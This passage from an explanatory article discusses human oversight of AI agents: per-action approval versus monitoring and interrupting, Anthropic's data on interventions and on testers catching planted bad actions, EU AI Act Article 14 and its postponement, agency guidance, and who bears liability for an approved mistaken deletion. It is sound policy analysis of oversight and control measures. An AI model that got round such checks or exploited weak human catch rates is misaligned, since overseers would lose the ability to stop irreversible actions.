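According to IMDA, the pharmaceutical company MSD already does something similar internally. It sorts its agents into five levels. Agents at the lowest levels get a quick review, those in the middle get an impact assessment, and those at the higher levels may also need an architecture review and testing. MSD won't enable the higher levels of autonomy until it has software that enforces its policies while the agents run. MSD knows its own systems better than an outside issuer would, but it has a conflict of interest because it is judging its own agents. An issuer paid by developers would have one too, since being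 strict might lose it customers.

### The dispute over mandatory approval

In February 2026, Anthropic argued that it was too early to mandate particular ways for people to work with agents. In its view, requiring approval of every action would cause friction without necessarily making anyone safer. It wants rules to focus on whether people can effectively monitor agents and intervene.

Anthropic based this mainly on its finding that experienced users move from approving actions to watching and interrupting. It also reported that from August to December 2025, Claude Code's success rate on its staff's hardest tasks doubled, while human interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session. Fewer interventions can therefore accompany better results, but a better model would produce both, and success at a task isn't the same as safety. The low catch rate of Anthropic's testers, published in August,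 is stronger evidence against making people approve every action.

Anthropic has a commercial interest in this position because it sells agents, and every mandatory prompt makes them slower to use. Six months later it made auto mode the default, which a rule requiring human approval of every action would have forbidden. This interest is a reason to check its evidence carefully, though the argument could still be right.

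The evidence also comes overwhelmingly from programming. Anthropic acknowledges that software is unusually easy to supervise because people can test and review it before release. The company expects the move away from approvals to be slower or look different in fields where checking the work takes as much expertise as doing it.

The most serious objection is that an employee with a stop button can't react fast enough to prevent actions like the shop's email. Anthropic could reply that such an employee isn't really in a position to intervene, so its standard would require more. But Anthropic also opposes "requiring particular forms of involvement", which seems to rule out mandatory approval even for irreversible actions.

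A compromise would require that a person has a real chance to stop an irreversible action before it takes effect, but leave the method open. The shop could comply with an approval prompt, an outbox that holds emails for an hour, or a waiting period before deletion. The outbox would count only if someone was likely to check it within the hour and recognise a mistake. A regulator could test this by planting bad actions, as Anthropic did with its testers, and measuring how many of them people catch.

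### What official texts require

The most important binding text is the EU's AI Act. *Article 14*, in the European Commission's version, requires developers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Those overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, stay aware that they may rely on it too much, override or reverse its output, and halt it with a stop button or a similar procedure. The safeguards must be proportionate to the system's risks and autonomy.

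Article 14 of the EU AI Act doesn't mention irreversible actions, though a regulator might conclude that proportionate safeguards include approval before such actions. The article requires confirmation before anyone acts only for remote biometric identification, where two competent people must separately verify a match. This requirement has exceptions for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum.

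Nor does Article 14 apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed it, citing delays in technical standards and in setting up national authorities. The new dates are:

- 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses that the Act lists, such as hiring;
- 2 August 2028 for AI in certain products that already fall under EU safety law, such as medical devices.

Systems already on the market by then are exempt unless their design changes significantly afterwards. High-risk systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. The shop's agent is probably not a high-risk system.

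Other official texts from 2026 deal more directly with agents, and some name irreversible actions, but they are guidance:

- Singapore's framework, which names permanent deletion, communications and payments, is voluntary. Conventus Law describes it as an addition to the country's existing non-binding frameworks.
- In May, six agencies from the United States, Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom published *Careful Adoption of Agentic Artificial Intelligence (AI) Services*, as CISA (2026), the US cybersecurity agency, announced. Mondaq's *CISA and ASD's ACSC publish joint guidance on securing agentic AI systems* reports that it recommends human oversight of "high-impact or irreversible actions" and puts reversibility ahead of efficiency.
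- In October, a global financial watchdog called on firms to set clear, risk-based triggers for when agents must seek human approval, according to The Express Tribune's *Global financial watchdog calls for more human oversight of agentic AI* (2026).
- In November, the UK's Financial Conduct Authority published its expectations for agents in financial services, in the FCA's *Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026). The firms it regulates also remain bound by its existing rules.

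None of these texts requires the shop to ask anyone before its agent sends the email. Existing law still matters, however. For example, UK and EU data protection law already covers the accidental destruction of personal data, whether a person or an agent causes it. *AI agents* (Neely, 2026) quotes a director of the ICO, the UK's data protection regulator, as saying that an agent's autonomy "is not an excuse for poor compliance". The ICO is collecting evidence for guidance and a statutory code on agents.

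### Who answers for an approved mistake

If the employee approves the deletion without realising that it includes 38 subscribers, the shop is still responsible to them. In most legal systems, a business is responsible to outsiders for mistakes that its employees make in the course of their work, and using an agent doesn't change that. IMDA likewise holds that the organisations that deploy agents and the people who oversee them remain accountable for what the agents do.

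It is less clear whether the shop can recover its loss from the agent's maker. Article 14 has no rule about who pays when someone approves an action without understanding it. IMDA advises organisations to settle each side's obligations, including any performance guarantees, in their contracts. If the shop accepted terms that make users responsible for whatever they approve, it may well bear the whole loss.

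The information in the prompt should also matter. If the prompt showed that 38 of the customers pay yearly, the employee was careless. If it showed only a command with 412 customer numbers, the click is poor evidence that anyone agreed to delete subscribers. IMDA recommends short, clear requests that state the risk, and reviewers with enough expertise to judge them. Article 14 will require providers of high-risk systems to enable overseers to interpret the output correctly, so an unreadable prompt could eventually count as the provider's failure.

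There are practical reasons not to put all the blame on the person who clicked. If users bore the entire loss whenever they approved an action, a maker could reduce its own liability by adding more prompts, however carelessly users answered them, and would have little reason to improve what the prompts show. Makers and employers can also prevent losses in ways the employee can't: the maker can build in a delay or an undo function, and the employer can restrict the agent's permissions and keep a backup.

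A private user has no employer to absorb a loss. If someone approves a payment that their personal agent addressed to the wrong recipient, whether they get the money back depends on consumer law, the payment service's rules and the terms they accepted.
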